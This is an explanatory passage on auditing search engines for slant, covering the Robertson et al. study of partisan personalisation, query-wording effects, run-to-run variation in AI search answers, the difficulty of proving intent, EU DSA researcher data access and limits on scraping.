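The Google Shopping case concerned a slant that affected everyone who searched for products. Ronald Robertson, who had earlier run voting experiments with Robert Epstein, led a study of whether Google shows different political news to different people. The researchers surveyed Americans around the 2018 and 2020 elections and asked them to install a browser extension that saved the first page of results from each Google search. They combined these pages with records of what participants opened.

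The final version, published in 2023, used 102,114 sets of results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020, according to Stening (2023) in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan*. The figures below come from the 2022 preprint, whose samples were slightly larger.

Robertson and colleagues scored news sites by who had shared them in a large panel of Twitter users, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). They then compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats. The table shows the gap.

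| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they opened from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites they visited in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed was only slightly larger than the difference in score between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* (0.026). The gap in what people visited equalled the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. Participants' queries and demographics largely explained the small differences in what Google showed them. The researchers conclude that people's own choices did more than Google's selection to lead them to partisan news.

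Unreliable news sites appeared on 2.05 percent of Google results pages in 2018 and 0.72 percent in 2020. Strong Republicans generally visited more of these sites than strong Democrats did, but Google did not show strong Republicans more of them.

This is good evidence against strong political personalisation, but it doesn't show that Google's results were neutral. If Google had favoured one party equally for everyone, the gap between the groups would have been zero. The average scores fell slightly on the Democratic side, but we can't tell from them whether the results were biased, because a score of 0 means that equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans shared a site, not that its reporting is balanced.

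The participants also chose whether to install the extension, which worked only on desktop computers. Because the researchers scored whole websites, they could not detect a slanted choice of articles from a single newspaper.

### What should auditors compare the results with?

Auditors need a standard of fairness to call a ranking slanted, and no agreed neutral ranking exists. In the earlier laptop example, 15 of 20 reviews preferred laptop X. Giving both laptops equal space would overrepresent the minority view, but matching the proportions in the reviews would treat every review as equally good.

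Auditors can compare one search engine with another, but the second engine also makes debatable choices. Poudel and Weninger (2026), in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, found significant differences in the sources that major engines prioritised on contentious topics. Auditors can't tell from these differences which engine, if any, is slanted.

Regulators can avoid part of this problem by requiring equal treatment. They can then check whether an operator applies the same criteria and display options to its own services as to others, without working out the ideal order of results. This approach works better for an operator's products than for political news, where people disagree about which sources deserve equal treatment.

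#### The searcher's own wording

Searchers can slant their results by how they phrase a query. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, people stated their beliefs about six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a query to learn more about each. Between 9 and 34 percent of the queries leaned in one direction, depending on the topic.

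People's beliefs predicted the direction of their queries, but only weakly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, which explains only about 12 percent of the variation. 8 percent of these participants said they wrote their query to confirm what they already believed, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

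To test whether the wording of a search affects beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's later beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned query. In a follow-up, they gave people different caffeine queries but secretly showed everyone the same results. The groups' beliefs did not differ, so the results had caused the effect, not the wording itself.

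The effect extended to a real choice in a study of 346 students in the Netherlands. Of those who had searched for the health benefits of caffeine, 52 percent chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for its risks.

An auditor who finds that two groups see different pages has to check whether the groups typed different queries. Having both groups use identical queries removes this difference, but the auditor may then miss what happens when people use their own words.

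Operators still decide how closely to follow a one-sided query. When Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that returned broader results, participants' beliefs changed, and they rated those results about as useful and relevant as the results for their own queries. Asking people to consider the opposite query before they searched only about halved the effect of a one-sided query. It is therefore reasonable to audit how an engine responds to such queries, even though searchers write them.

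#### Changes over time and between places

Search results also vary for ordinary reasons. A query for a pub should produce different pages in different cities, and Google was making about 13 changes a day to its search engine in 2023. If an auditor collected one group of pages in March and another in April, Google would have made about 400 changes in between at that rate. It is safer to collect both groups at the same time and from the same places, then repeat the comparison later.

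An auditor studying a suspected change can't collect results from before and after it at the same time, but can track queries that the change should not have affected. If the operator's share of results rises for laptops but not for recipes, a general shift in the ranking is a less likely explanation.

#### AI answers that vary between runs

Generative search adds more random variation, because a system can cite different pages when someone repeats the same question. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) measured this variation in Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini. Sielinski, who works for a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers, submitted 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) daily for nine days and, in a separate test, every ten minutes.

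In one set of SearchGPT answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5 percent of the citations (95 percent confidence interval 5.5 to 12.5) and Runner's World about 6.0 percent (4.0 to 8.0). Overlapping intervals don't by themselves rule out a real difference, but a rough calculation puts the margin of error on the 3.5-point gap at about 4 points. An auditor could not safely conclude from this sample that SearchGPT generally cites Tom's Guide more often.

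Sielinski found that the cited pages were largely stable, so changes to them did not explain most of the variation. Sielinski also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Google was inconsistent about whether it showed an AI Overview for 33 percent of queries. Auditors of these systems therefore have to repeat each query as well as use many different ones. A user's screenshot of one strange answer shows that the system produced it once, but not how often it does.

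### Why a pattern does not prove intent

Suppose an audit of 1,000 laptop searches finds the operator's own page in first place 60 percent of the time, although independent reviewers prefer other pages. The operator might have secretly added a bonus to its own page's score. It might have given too much weight to loading speed, which happens to favour pages on its own servers, or trained its ranker on clicks from people who already knew its brand. All three would produce the same results.

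The audit would be strong evidence that the results were slanted if people accepted the reviewers' standard. To call it manipulation, the auditor would need evidence that someone had slanted them deliberately. That evidence usually has to come from internal documents or people who worked on the system.

In its 2026 decision, the Commission concluded that Google "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking the rule, according to PPC Land. The Commission based this on the clear wording of the law, repeated exchanges with the company and a proposal from Google itself, none of which users would have seen in the search results.

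An audit can be useful even without evidence of intent. Searchers get the same poor recommendation whether the operator chose it deliberately or by mistake, and an operator that learns of a mistake can fix it.

### Who can get the data?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines. They can request publicly accessible data directly from the company under Article 40(12), or ask a national regulator to approve access to internal data under Article 40(4). The internal data could include records of the experiments operators run on users, which researchers have asked for.

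Researchers can use public data only if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data, according to the European Commission (2025). They can request only the data they need to study the systemic risks that operators must assess, so a study of political slant would qualify more easily than a study of commercial slant.

Access to internal data has stricter conditions. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, meet detailed security standards and apply separately for each platform. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough. Ireland handles most of these applications because many of the largest companies have their European headquarters there.

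The internal route opened on 28 October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that a research team submitted that day. The reply came in February 2026, after about 80 working days, and rejected the application on five of seven counts. For example, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or shown clearly enough that they were independent of commercial interests. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience was probably not the main problem.

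Regulators had received 49 data access applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained access. In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on search engines that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns's (2026) notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

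Weller also said that outsiders know much less about the data search engines hold than about social media data. Researchers have to describe records they have never seen. The law requires companies to publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Weller called the existing ones superficial.

Companies object that their data is highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. The privacy concern is still serious for search records, because people type names, addresses and medical worries into search engines. It is much weaker for results pages that auditors collect with invented queries, which reveal nothing about anyone's searches.

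#### Limits on scraping

Auditors who can't get data from an operator can scrape results pages, meaning they collect them with a program. Google has made this harder. In January 2025 it introduced SearchGuard, which blocks automated queries. That September it stopped supporting a setting that displayed 100 results on one page, so a program that used to send one request may now need ten for the same results.

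Companies have also gone to court over scraped search results. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, alleging that they had taken Reddit users' posts from Google's results pages. In December, Google sued one of the three, SerpApi, which sells data from search results, alleging that it had evaded SearchGuard and copied protected material. These lawsuits target commercial companies, but auditors who buy results from such companies could lose a source of data.

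Operators have legitimate security reasons to block automated queries. Large numbers of queries use up computing power, and a spammer testing fake pages may send much the same requests as an auditor. But an operator that blocks both also protects itself from scrutiny.

European law gives qualified researchers some protection. In a decision against X, the European Commission found that the company had unlawfully blocked independent researchers from accessing public data, including by preventing scraping. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, platforms can't use their terms of service to ban scraping by qualified researchers. This reduces the legal risk, but researchers still have to get past technical barriers.

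Small audits remain possible without this access. Saving the two groups of 207 pages in the earlier example by hand would take about seven hours, at one minute a page. Larger audits can use browser extensions, which record pages that volunteers request themselves. This method also depends partly on the operator. Robertson and colleagues used Google's own record of users' activity to measure clicks in 2018, but Google had changed that record by 2020, and they had to build a replacement.
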